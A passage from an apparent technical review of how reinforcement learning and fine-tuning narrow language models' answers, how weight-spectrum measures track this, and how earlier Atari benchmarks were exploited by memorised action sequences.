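Some of these successes must be chance. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% yields no correct answer in 256 samples 77% of the time, and may well yield one in the next 256. Chen and colleagues give an exact test. If the success rate has not changed and the two sets of samples contain c correct answers in total, the probability that all c are in the second set is

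C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This probability is 50% for one correct answer, 3% for five and less than 1% for seven. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had only one correct answer and 3 had at least five. Those 3 clear cases are about 1% of the 265 problems that the base model had failed. By the end of training, the model still solved 38 of those 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved, a net loss of 114.

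Chance alone would produce about as many apparent gains as losses, so the excess of losses is real. Of the lost problems, 32 had at least five correct answers before training. A falling total can hide new successes, as Chen and colleagues argue, but their counts don't show how many of the 38 gains are genuine. A rise in success rate from 0.1% to 2% might also be better described as sharpening than as a new ability.

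### Overtraining on solved problems

Chen and colleagues explain the losses by where training spends its effort. As described earlier, a single success in eight samples suggests that a problem has almost nothing left to add to pass@256. The derivative of pass@k with respect to p, the chance of solving the problem in one try, makes this precise:

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

If p is the chance that a single sample is correct, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k − 1). For k = 256, this is 256 at p = 0 but only about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8, so raising p further on a problem the model already solves one time in eight adds almost nothing to pass@256. Training on such a problem still concentrates probability on the solutions that were sampled, which can reduce coverage on other problems. On Minerva and OlympiadBench together, training passes 5 to 20 raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and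 lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues trained separate models, each of which learned only from problems with a particular number of successes in eight samples. Learning only from problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both of the difficult benchmarks they report. Learning from problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the decline grew with the number of successes.

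A model can learn from problems it never solves, but not with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and so has nothing to learn from when every answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the average. Training then made the sampled wrong answers less likely and left more probability for everything else, including any correct answers. The model could also already solve many of these problems if given enough samples. A problem with a pass@256 of 90% produces no correct answer in eight samples 93% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that avoiding well-solved problems in training protects coverage, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned to solve problems it previously could not.

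Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), the method they derive from this, gives each problem a weight according to how much it could still add to pass@k:

1. Sample n answers to the problem and count the successes, m.
2. Treat every success rate as equally plausible beforehand and update on the result. This gives a range of plausible rates, described by a Beta(m + 1, n − m + 1) distribution.
3. Average the derivative k(1 − p)^(k−1) over that distribution and use the result as the problem's weight.
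4. Skip the problem if its weight is negligible.

With no successes, the average works out to k(n + 1)/(n + k). Chen and colleagues set n to 8 and k to 16, so the weight is 16 × 9/24 = 6. It falls to 2.1 after one success, 0.66 after two and 0.19 after three, and the method skips problems with four or more. They combined BBG with W-RF, an existing method that reduces the weight of correct answers so that training relies more on discouraging wrong ones. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 in per cent:

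| Benchmark | Base model | W-RF, 20 passes | W-RF, 5 passes | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.1 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

On the first three benchmarks, BBG kept the base model's coverage and most of the gain in pass@1. It clearly exceeded the base model only on AIME, where the ten-point difference is three problems out of 30. Stopping W-RF after five passes gave much of the same protection. All the figures come from one training run per method on one 7-billion-parameter model.

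### Where post-training removes variety

RLVR is usually the last of several training stages, and most of the narrowing may happen before it. Karouzos and colleagues measured 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, from arithmetic and programming to summaries, stories and contested political questions. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and used four measures of variety:

- the number of different word sequences, adjusted for length;
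- the average distance in meaning between two answers, computed from a numerical representation of each;
- how often one answer contradicts another or fails to follow from it, as judged by a separate model;
- the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct answers, which is 1 if all 16 have the same meaning and 16 if they are unrelated.

The Think and Instruct branches described earlier went through SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RLVR. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. These are the average changes in variety of meaning, as percentages of the base model's:

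| Branch | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Averaged over these tasks, reinforcement learning caused little of the loss of variety, but it had large effects on problems with checkable answers. On GSM8K, the RLVR stage of the Instruct branch removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's. RL-Zero's outputs were varied, but it scored much lower on GSM8K than Think did, between 50% and 61% compared with 93%.

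Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different timing to the training data. After SFT, Think had little variety left for DPO to remove, while Instruct still had more. The branches also differ in their starting points and answer formats, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

Karouzos and colleagues tested the effect of the format by making the Think models answer without written reasoning. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on geometry problems, but the answers were no more varied. So the format had not been suppressing variety that the weights still contained. Since they measured only final answers, the models' reasoning may have varied more than their answers did.

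Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on IFEval, the instruction-following test, and 57% to 64% remained on mathematics. On the programming benchmarks, 38% remained for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The narrowing was still a drawback on HumanEval, where the Think model beat Instruct on pass@1, by 87.7% to 81.2%, but lost on pass@16, by 95.7% to 98.2%.

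Supervised fine-tuning does not have to narrow a model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are the same. For three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is the sum of their squares, 0.38, the same as for about 2.6 equally likely answers. They divide the model's collision probability by that of the people or programs it is meant to imitate. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much.

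Before fine-tuning, three of the four models that Skobelev and colleagues tested were too uniform on social surveys, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Fine-tuning on enough real responses brought all four close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, where they measured structural similarity instead of exact matches, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides. They also prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model. A model that imitates its data well must therefore reproduce the variety in the data. This fits the steep loss of variety in the Think branch, whose data came from two teachers. The bound does not apply to RLVR, which has no target distribution of answers to imitate.

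### Rehearsing the base model's answers

One way to preserve variety during reinforcement learning is to have the model rehearse questions it can already answer. In *The Choice of Divergence*, which compares KL penalties, Li and colleagues first have the base model answer every training question eight times. Questions it nearly always gets right go into a rehearsal set, and the rest go into an exploration set. The model then trains for reward on the exploration set, with no penalty for drifting from the base model. On the rehearsal set, it trains only to stay close to the base model's stored correct answers.

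With forward KL, the rehearsal term is the average of log(p(y)/π(y)) over the stored answers. The base model's probability p is fixed, so training can reduce this average only by raising the trained model's probability π for those answers. This makes rehearsal a form of supervised fine-tuning on answers the base model wrote. A variant uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

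Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on BIRD and also tested it on Spider, a set of queries about other databases. The greedy and pass@16 scores, in per cent, were:

| Training | BIRD greedy | BIRD pass@16 | Spider greedy | Spider pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
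| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

Both methods improved on GRPO on every reported measure, but neither kept all of the starting model's coverage. Rehearsing every question raised pass@16 on BIRD to 76.6%, above the starting model's, but lowered the greedy score to 57.4%, below GRPO's. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO itself raised average pass@k from 65.4% to 67.7%, and the Jensen–Shannon variant reached 70.7%. These averages use at most 64 samples per problem, so the starting model may still overtake the trained models at larger k.

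Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, replay only what the model is losing. They first studied this loss of diversity in a simulation with 300 possible responses. Two groups of responses were correct and equally likely at the start, and training drew 8, 16 or 32 samples at each step. Chance differences between the samples grew until one group dominated, usually faster with fewer samples. In a larger set of 900 runs, 832 reached a point where one group was expected to appear less than once per step. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 steps.

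Their remedy, Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR), samples 128 answers to each training question from the base model, discards the wrong ones and keeps up to three correct ones that differ as much as possible in meaning. During GRPO, it compares the probability of each stored answer under the base model with its probability under the current model. If d is the average drop in log-probability per token, the answer gets a replay weight of

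max(1 − exp(−d), 0)

An answer that has not become less likely gets a weight of zero. A drop of 0.1 gives a weight of about 0.1, and a drop of 1 gives 0.63. TAR applies the same formula to single tokens, so the correction mainly affects the parts of the solution that training has suppressed. This limits the risk, described in the previous section, that repeated supervised training on a fixed set of the model's own answers will itself cause forgetting.

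Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 36.7% on pass@1 and 59.9% on pass@8 across six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO raised these scores to 37.9% and 60.2%, and TAR raised them to 41.2% and 61.1%. TAR also restored about 40% of the variety in equations and in meaning that GRPO had removed. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, TAR beat GRPO by 0.1 points on pass@1 and 1.5 on pass@8. Li, Galhotra and Cardie did not test beyond eight samples, and coverage losses usually become visible at larger sample counts. When they reran the forward-KL approach, it scored slightly below GRPO on pass@8 for both models, so its benefit may depend on the model and the task.

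Their comparisons also show that variety alone is a poor target. A method that rewarded varied correct answers left the smaller model with almost no repeated equations, but the model's pass@1 fell from 20.9% to 5.3%. When the researchers removed TAR's weighting of whole answers and replayed everything at full strength, the larger model's answers became more varied and its pass@1 dropped from 41.2% to 38.5%, because it had barely changed from the base model.

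### When narrow predictions help

A model with very low entropy can sometimes write better text. Carlsson, Liu, Ward and colleagues (*The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, ICLR 2025) fine-tuned language models on a very small set of texts until their training loss was almost zero. The models then put nearly all their probability on a single next token, even for new texts. They repeated themselves much less than ordinary models tend to when writing long passages by greedy decoding, and people preferred their greedy continuations to text sampled from the original models. The hyperfitted models rarely copied their training texts.

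Entropy at each token doesn't measure variety within a text. A model can be almost certain of every next word and still write a passage with a rich vocabulary. With greedy decoding, it will write the same passage every time it gets the same prompt, so it can supply one good story but not fifty different ones.

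## Measuring the weights after training on narrow data

How far a model's weights move during training is a poor guide to forgetting, because evolution strategies move most weights a long way at random. Several groups have therefore looked for a more specific sign of narrow training, either in the structure of the weight matrices or in the model's internal states. If such a sign exists, developers could detect overfitting without running benchmarks.

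### The spectral exponent alpha

Most of a language model's weights form matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A matrix W stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values, and their squares are the eigenvalues of WᵀW. In a large matrix of independent random numbers, the eigenvalues lie in a band with a sharp upper edge. Training pulls some of them far above the rest, and the frequency of large eigenvalues then often falls off roughly as a power of their size λ:

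p(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

The exponent alpha describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. When alpha is low, the distribution has a heavy tail, with a few eigenvalues much larger than the others. Researchers often estimate it from the k largest eigenvalues with the Hill estimator:

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ_i / λ_0)

The sum runs over those k eigenvalues, and λ_0 is the next largest. If the top three are 4, 2 and 1.5 times as large as λ_0, alpha is 2.2. If they are 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2 times as large, alpha is 4.5.

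Heavy-tailed self-regularisation, the theory behind this measure, links alpha to the quality of training. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, associate a high alpha with undertrained layers and a low one with well-trained or overtrained layers. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) gives an optimum of about 2, so the lowest alpha is not the best. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, use the same estimator as Hu, Goel and colleagues but describe high-alpha layers as overtrained. This is probably a slip, since Yuanzhe Hu and Yaoqing Yang co-wrote both of those papers, but it shows how loosely researchers have interpreted alpha.

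Alpha also depends on the shape of the matrix. Hu and colleagues point out that the final layer of an image classifier can look badly trained merely because its matrix is 512 by 100. They correct for this by cutting every matrix into blocks of the same proportions before estimating alpha.

Alpha and related measures have predicted the quality of trained models well, at least within groups of similar ones. But in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) concede that such measures "lack a rigorous statistical justification". Michael Mahoney, who helped found the theory, is a co-author. The paper derives a related measure from the final layer's weights, and this measure tracked quality in several families of vision and language models. The derivation assumes that the final layer fits the training data exactly, but the paper acknowledges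 that this is often untrue of large language models. Even a reliable correlation across finished models would not show that a small shift in one model's alpha indicates harm.

### Effective rank

The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every direction in which it has any effect, however weak. Effective rank gives less weight to the weak ones. It uses each direction's share of the total, p_i = σ_i / Σσ_j, where σ_i is the singular value for direction i, and applies the entropy formula to these shares:

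effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Here are three matrices with an ordinary rank of 4:

| Shares of the four directions | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.6 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.2 |

Researchers apply the formula to a weight matrix, to the change training makes to it, or to the internal states a model computes for a collection of texts. For internal states, the shares are shares of variance, so a low value means that the states for different texts differ in only a few ways. It does not measure how varied the model's answers to one prompt are.

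The evidence is mixed on whether a high effective rank is a sign of rich representations, as people often assume. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OLMo models on Python code. The effective rank of the matrix that converts internal states into token scores did not reliably predict how well the models learned, and forgetting was largely independent of it. The models with the most collapsed matrices tended to perform best, even after fine-tuning.

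### Four training runs

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, applied both measures directly to the question of narrow data. Their term "benchmark shadow" means much the same as benchmark overfitting. They trained four language models from scratch, each with about 0.6 billion parameters, on about 1.2 trillion tokens:

- the broad-data model had varied data without duplicates throughout;
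- the high-rate model had the same data, but its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stayed high instead of falling;
- the repetition model spent the first half of training on a random 10% of that half's data, with every sample repeated ten times;
- the rewritten-data model spent the first half on text that another language model had rewritten into common words and standard forms.

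The repetition and rewritten-data models returned to the broad data after about 36,000 steps. Zou and colleagues treat a matrix as healthy if its alpha lies between 2 and 6, with lower values pointing to overfitting and higher ones to undertraining. These are the shares of healthy matrices, in per cent:

| Model | Step 2,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 72,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad data | 60.7 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 78.6 |
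| High learning rate | 62.1 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| Repetition | 58.9 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 80.4 | 81.3 |
| Rewritten data | 61.2 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 77.2 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that a model largely recovers from repetition, while narrowing the range of its data leaves lasting damage.

### Is the damage lasting?

The final figures give this conclusion little support. Each model has 32 layers, so if the count covers the seven main matrices in each, the total is 224, which fits the reported shares. The broad-data model then ended with 176 healthy matrices and the rewritten-data model with 173, so the lasting damage amounts to three matrices. The broad-data model itself lost seven between step 20,000 and the end, although its data had not changed. That loss narrowed the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 1.4, since the rewritten-data model's share was the same at both steps.

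The repetition model, which saw a tenth of the data ten times, ended with 182 healthy matrices, six more than the broad-data model. Differences of this size are probably due to chance. If a gap of three in the other direction showed damage, this gap of six should show that repetition is good for a model. Zou and colleagues report no repeat runs, so we cannot tell how much two broad-data models trained with different random seeds would have differed.

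The learning rate had a much larger effect. The high-rate model ended with 137 healthy matrices, 39 fewer than the broad-data model, though both were trained on the same text. A similarly low share in a released model could therefore come from a high learning rate rather than narrow data.

Zou and colleagues also report no benchmark scores for the four models, so nobody knows whether the model trained on rewritten data was worse at anything. Their abstract lists better narrow scores and weaker general development among the findings, but this experiment cannot establish either.

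A separate experiment in the same paper does report both alpha and benchmark scores. Zou and colleagues removed repeated instructions from the training data of a model that handles images and text. The share of healthy matrices fell from 61.6% to 58.9%, a drop of six matrices if the total is again 224. Yet the model's scores improved in four of five benchmark categories and fell by 1.3 points in the fifth. They acknowledge that the overall share can fail to reflect changes that matter for a task.

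### Differences between layers

An average over a whole model could hide damage in a few layers, so it helps to look at the results layer by layer. The models differed most clearly in the value projections, the matrices that determine what information attention passes from one token to another. Alpha changed fairly smoothly from layer to layer in the broad-data and high-rate models, but more erratically in the two models with narrowed data, especially in the deeper layers. The repetition model mostly returned to the normal pattern, while the rewritten-data model kept high values in its upper layers. The feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately, hardly differed between models.

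This evidence is better than the overall shares because the learning rate does not seem to explain it. Still, the researchers compared the curves by eye, with one run per condition and several measures to choose from. They also describe the repetition model as largely recovered in the text on changes in effective rank, but note strong swings in its middle and upper layers at the end of training in a figure caption. Several broad-data runs with different seeds would show how erratic the curves are by chance.

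### How far this resembles tuning for a benchmark

None of the four models was trained to do well on a benchmark. The rewriting instructions called for ordinary text in very simple words and all code in JavaScript, but they left exercises, probably the part of the data most like benchmark questions, unchanged. The timing was unusual too, because developers normally tune for benchmarks near the end of training and the narrow phase for these models ended halfway through. Zou and colleagues present the conditions as simplified stand-ins and do not claim to have reproduced any real benchmark-oriented dataset.

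Alpha may be a poor measure of later stages of training. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 with Tülu 3, a version trained further on instructions, preferences and verifiable rewards. The two had almost identical eigenvalue distributions, with an alpha of about 2.85. Zhang and colleagues use this stability to trace which base model a released model comes from. It also means that post-training can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing alpha much.

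Zou and colleagues tested whether their patterns occur in real models by comparing three that handle images and text. Each has about 4 billion parameters and is derived from Qwen3-4B-Base. The table shows how much each model's value projections changed from that base, along with its scores on MathVision (math problems with pictures) and DocVQA (questions about documents).

| Model | Change from the base | MathVision | DocVQA |
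|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | about 145% in layers 2–20, 20% elsewhere | 51.6 | 95.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | about 20% | 54.4 | 92.4 |
| AndesVL | about 20% | 27.1 | 96.0 |

AndesVL is strong on documents and weak on reasoning, which Zou and colleagues associate with shallow changes to the base model. But these matrices changed just as little in InternVL3.5, which had the highest MathVision score. AndesVL does stand out from the other two models in how much effective rank changes between the ordinary and reasoning versions. But with three models and many possible measures, the weakest model will almost always stand out on at least one. The models also differ in training data, training methods and image processing, any of which could explain the scores, so Zou and colleagues call this comparison correlational.

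### What a random change would look like

In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fine-tuned two small models, with 0.5 and 0.36 billion parameters, and compared the change in each weight matrix with a random matrix of the same shape, a kind of control that *Benchmark Shadows* lacks.

How broad the weight change looks depends on the measure. For Qwen2.5-0.5B after training on instructions, 97% of the possible directions were at least 1% as strong as the strongest, compared with 99.6% for noise, so by this measure the change looks almost random. Its effective rank was 12% below that of noise. Its stable rank, which is 1 divided by the strongest direction's share of the squared singular values, was 78% below. All three measures describe the same matrices, which have a few strong directions and many weak ones. A researcher who reports only one measure, without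 a baseline, can therefore call the same change broad or narrow.

A concentrated change was also a poor sign of what the model had learned. When Altaf trained Qwen on different kinds of text, the stable rank of the change, as a fraction of the maximum, was 0.097 for instructions, 0.093 for Wikipedia articles, 0.094 for Python code and 0.042 for Wikipedia articles with scrambled word order. The scrambled articles had the least to learn but produced the most concentrated change. He then trained the instruction-tuned model on pairs of better and worse answers, and a second copy on the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half. On new pairs, the model trained with correct labels preferred the better answer 65% of the time, and the other copy did so 51% of the time, about chance. The stable ranks of the two changes were nearly the same, at 0.053 and 0.055.

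The effective rank of the complete weight matrices is even less informative. Wu and colleagues took its stability as evidence that post-training is superficial, and Altaf responded with measurements from Qwen3-0.6B. Post-training changed the effective rank by 0.13%, while GSM8K accuracy rose from 59.5% to 64.5%. A random change to the weights of the same size changed the effective rank by 0.5% but cut accuracy to between 4% and 6%. Effective rank is unlikely to detect benchmark overfitting if it barely changes when a model loses most of its accuracy.

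Altaf also found that partly undoing post-training could make answers more varied. Shrinking the whole weight change in Qwen3-0.6B by about a quarter raised pass@1 on GSM8K from 62.3% to 65.8% and pass@8 from 85.1% to 87.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, a similar reduction lowered average accuracy from 25.9% to 22.9% but raised pass@4 from 46.6% to 54.0%. The GPQA result may be due to chance, since Altaf made about thirty such comparisons and this benchmark has only 198 questions. The method needs no further training, so it could still help show how much coverage post-training has suppressed.

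### Representations before and after training

Internal states change more visibly during training than the weights do. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the effective rank of the final internal state over thousands of texts. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1, the effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and again during training on preferences, then fell during RLVR. They also tested the model on AMC 2023, the competition set on which Yue and colleagues had tried higher temperatures. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model scored higher at pass@16 than it had before RLVR, but lower at pass@256.

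This seems to link a narrower representation to a loss of coverage, but Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. Two other results are evidence against treating a fall in effective rank as damage. During the pretraining of several models, they found that effective rank first grew and then shrank, and accuracy on factual questions improved most while it was shrinking. The training stage that most reduces output diversity also does not necessarily lower effective rank. Supervised fine-tuning raised it in Tülu 3.1, although the same kind of training removed most of the variety of answers in the Think branch of Olmo 3. The Tülu and Olmo results come from different models and measure different quantities, since effective rank compares a model's states across texts and answer variety compares its answers to a single prompt.

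*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) distinguishes a fall in effective rank from a loss of information. The study gave three pairs of Qwen models, before and after post-training, sequences from an unfamiliar artificial process, then tried to read the process's hidden state from the models' internal states. Post-training lowered the effective rank in the later half of the network by 12% to 19%, but the share of the variance taken up by the part of the hidden state that does not affect the next token rose. If narrowing simply discarded information not needed to predict the next token, that share should have fallen.

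Other researchers have compared individual features, the recurring patterns of activity that seem to represent particular concepts. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning gave models many new features and suppressed a good part of the old ones, while reinforcement learning left most of the old ones in place. This fits both the milder forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues found with GRPO and the view that RLVR mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the strongest single direction of the weight changes was enough to recover the trained model's reasoning preferences. These results don't rule out narrowing, because a model can keep every feature and still use the same few for each answer.

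The clearest internal damage comes from a more extreme case. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model on time series (sequences of measurements). The effective rank of its internal states for text fell from about 165 to 25, and the model became much worse at predicting text. For time series, the effective rank fell only moderately, so testing the model only on its new task would have missed most of the damage. Time series differ from ordinary text much more than benchmark questions do, so this is not evidence that tuning for a benchmark has a similar effect.

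### Equal outputs from different internals

A model might also have a flaw that no test of its current outputs can reveal. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means that the network handles one idea with several separate mechanisms, such as counting bricks one way and apples another. "Entangled" means that things which should be independent affect each other, so changing a person's hair colour in a generated image also changes the trees in the background.

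The main experiment by Kumar and colleagues uses a network that draws a single picture, a skull. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The skull comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the parents of each new generation. Kumar and colleagues converted the network behind the skull into a standard layered form. They then built a second network with the same layout, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture.

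The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but in different ways. Each neuron's activity across all the pixels is itself an image, so the researchers could look at every step. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and particular neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. The gradient-trained network built the skull from irregular patches and produced a symmetrical pattern only in its last layer. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or close an eye, while such changes in the other network distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

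Unlike ordinary overfitting, the difference between the two networks would not show up on a held-out test, because the picture covers every input the network can receive. It would matter only when someone tried to build on the networks, for instance by training them to draw a new face.

Kumar and colleagues extend this finding to language models by analogy. As evidence, they cite inconsistent behaviour, such as GPT-3 adding up pencils and pens correctly but getting chickens and ducks wrong. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they reply that it may cover more cases while remaining fractured inside. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test through behaviour. They also accept that a network trained on many skulls instead of one might discover symmetry. A language model learns from vast numbers of examples that share the same regularities, so its training favours discovering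 them much more strongly.

The disorder could also be an illusion if the network stores orderly features as combinations of neurons. Kumar and colleagues tested this by examining other combinations and by changing the weights in random directions, and the gradient-trained network still looked disordered. However, the two networks differ in more than whether they had an objective. The Picbreeder network grew from a simple one over many generations, guided by people who like symmetrical pictures. In earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when it had to reproduce a given picture than when Picbreeder's visitors guided it. This suggests that the fixed target is at least part of the cause, and that replacing gradients with evolution strategies would not remove the problem.

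Small transformers, which have the same type of architecture as language models, can learn orderly representations through gradient training. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), researchers trained them on artificial sequences generated by several separate processes. In one case, tracking every combination of the processes would have taken 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would have taken 10. The networks learned to track them separately. Ordinary text does not divide so cleanly into separate processes, so this result refutes only the claim that gradient training always produces fractured representations.

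Kumar and colleagues do not examine any model before and after benchmark tuning. Their hypothesis covers training towards any fixed objective, including next-token prediction, so a language model could be fractured well before its developers looked at a benchmark score.

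## What earlier reinforcement learning found

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered benchmark overfitting long before they trained language models, mostly with video games and simulated robots. An agent observes the state of an environment, such as the picture on a game screen, and chooses an action, such as pressing a button. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the agent learns to collect as much reward per episode as it can. For years, researchers usually tested an agent on the same game it had trained on.

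### The warning of 2011

In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) argued that this kind of test can mislead. They defined evaluation overfitting as performing well in a test but not in the target distribution, the range of conditions that the test should represent. In reinforcement learning, they were less worried about an agent memorising its data than about environment overfitting. This happens when designers choose the learning rate, starting values and state description with one environment in mind, so that the learning algorithm suits only that environment.

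Their extreme example is Mountain Car, a benchmark in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Researchers know the best policy, so a program with that policy built in would beat every algorithm that has to learn it. Nobody would take such a program seriously, but a designer who tries a hundred settings in the simulator builds in some of the same knowledge, usually without meaning to. Limited data keep designers in supervised learning unsure of what the test will contain, whereas a public simulator produces unlimited data, which lets designers remove almost all of that uncertainty.

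Whiteson and colleagues proposed testing agents on many environments drawn from a distribution. In their example, an agent hovers a helicopter in wind that differs from trial to trial, so tailoring it to one wind does not help. Designers may know the distribution and practise on it. But if the distribution matches real wind only roughly, they can end up tailoring the agent to the distribution's errors. To prevent this, a trusted third party can keep the distribution secret, give designers a few sample environments and test on others. Whiteson and colleagues doubted that this would work outside competitions, because the distribution would have to stay secret for as long as people wanted to compare algorithms.

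They also call it fitting when an algorithm is specialised for the target distribution, which is desirable, and overfitting when it is specialised for the test at the target's expense. This distinction helps with the dispute over whether developers are cheating when they adapt language models to multiple-choice questions. The answer depends on whether the target is general knowledge or the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, and benchmark designers seldom say which.

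### Memorised button presses

The Arcade Learning Environment lets programs play games for the Atari 2600, a console with no source of randomness. Each game started in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore score well by repeating a good sequence of actions without using the picture on the screen.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the Brute, an algorithm built to exploit determinism in Atari games. It stores the sequences of actions it has tried in a tree, replays the best one so far, and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. In an earlier evaluation, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

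To stop this, the researchers introduced sticky actions. At every step, the environment ignores the agent's new action with a probability of 25% and repeats the previous one. If a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that all 20 changes take effect on time is 0.75^20, or 0.3%. An agent that responds to the screen can correct for the delays. The table compares the Brute with DQN (deep Q-network), which learns to estimate the future reward of each action from the screen:

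| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

When the games were deterministic, the Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. Sticky actions removed most of the Brute's score on every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%. DQN's scores on these games therefore did not depend much on memorised sequences, even though the benchmark would have allowed memorisation. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, made sticky actions the default. In a comparison of DQN with a later agent, Rainbow, sticky actions usually lowered scores, but Rainbow stayed ahead.

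Random starting points give weaker protection. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) tested agents from 100 starting points per game, taken from a professional player's games. But each game was still deterministic after that, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* notes that methods like the Brute still do well because they can learn a separate sequence of actions for each start.

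The problem persists in newer games. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the Game Boy's random numbers depend on the player's input, so a trained agent could learn an exact series of button presses that catches a strong Pokémon on the first try. The paper suggests pressing random buttons after each reset, which amounts to a random start and probably has the same weakness.

An agent that does use the screen can still depend on familiar situations. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested a DQN agent on Amidar, a game in which the player earns rewards by tracing the lines of a grid. They started the agent on a board with one line segment already filled in, which left slightly less to do. It collected only about a tenth of its usual reward. No play from the normal start could have produced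 that board, so sticky actions would not have led the agent to it.

### New levels of the same game

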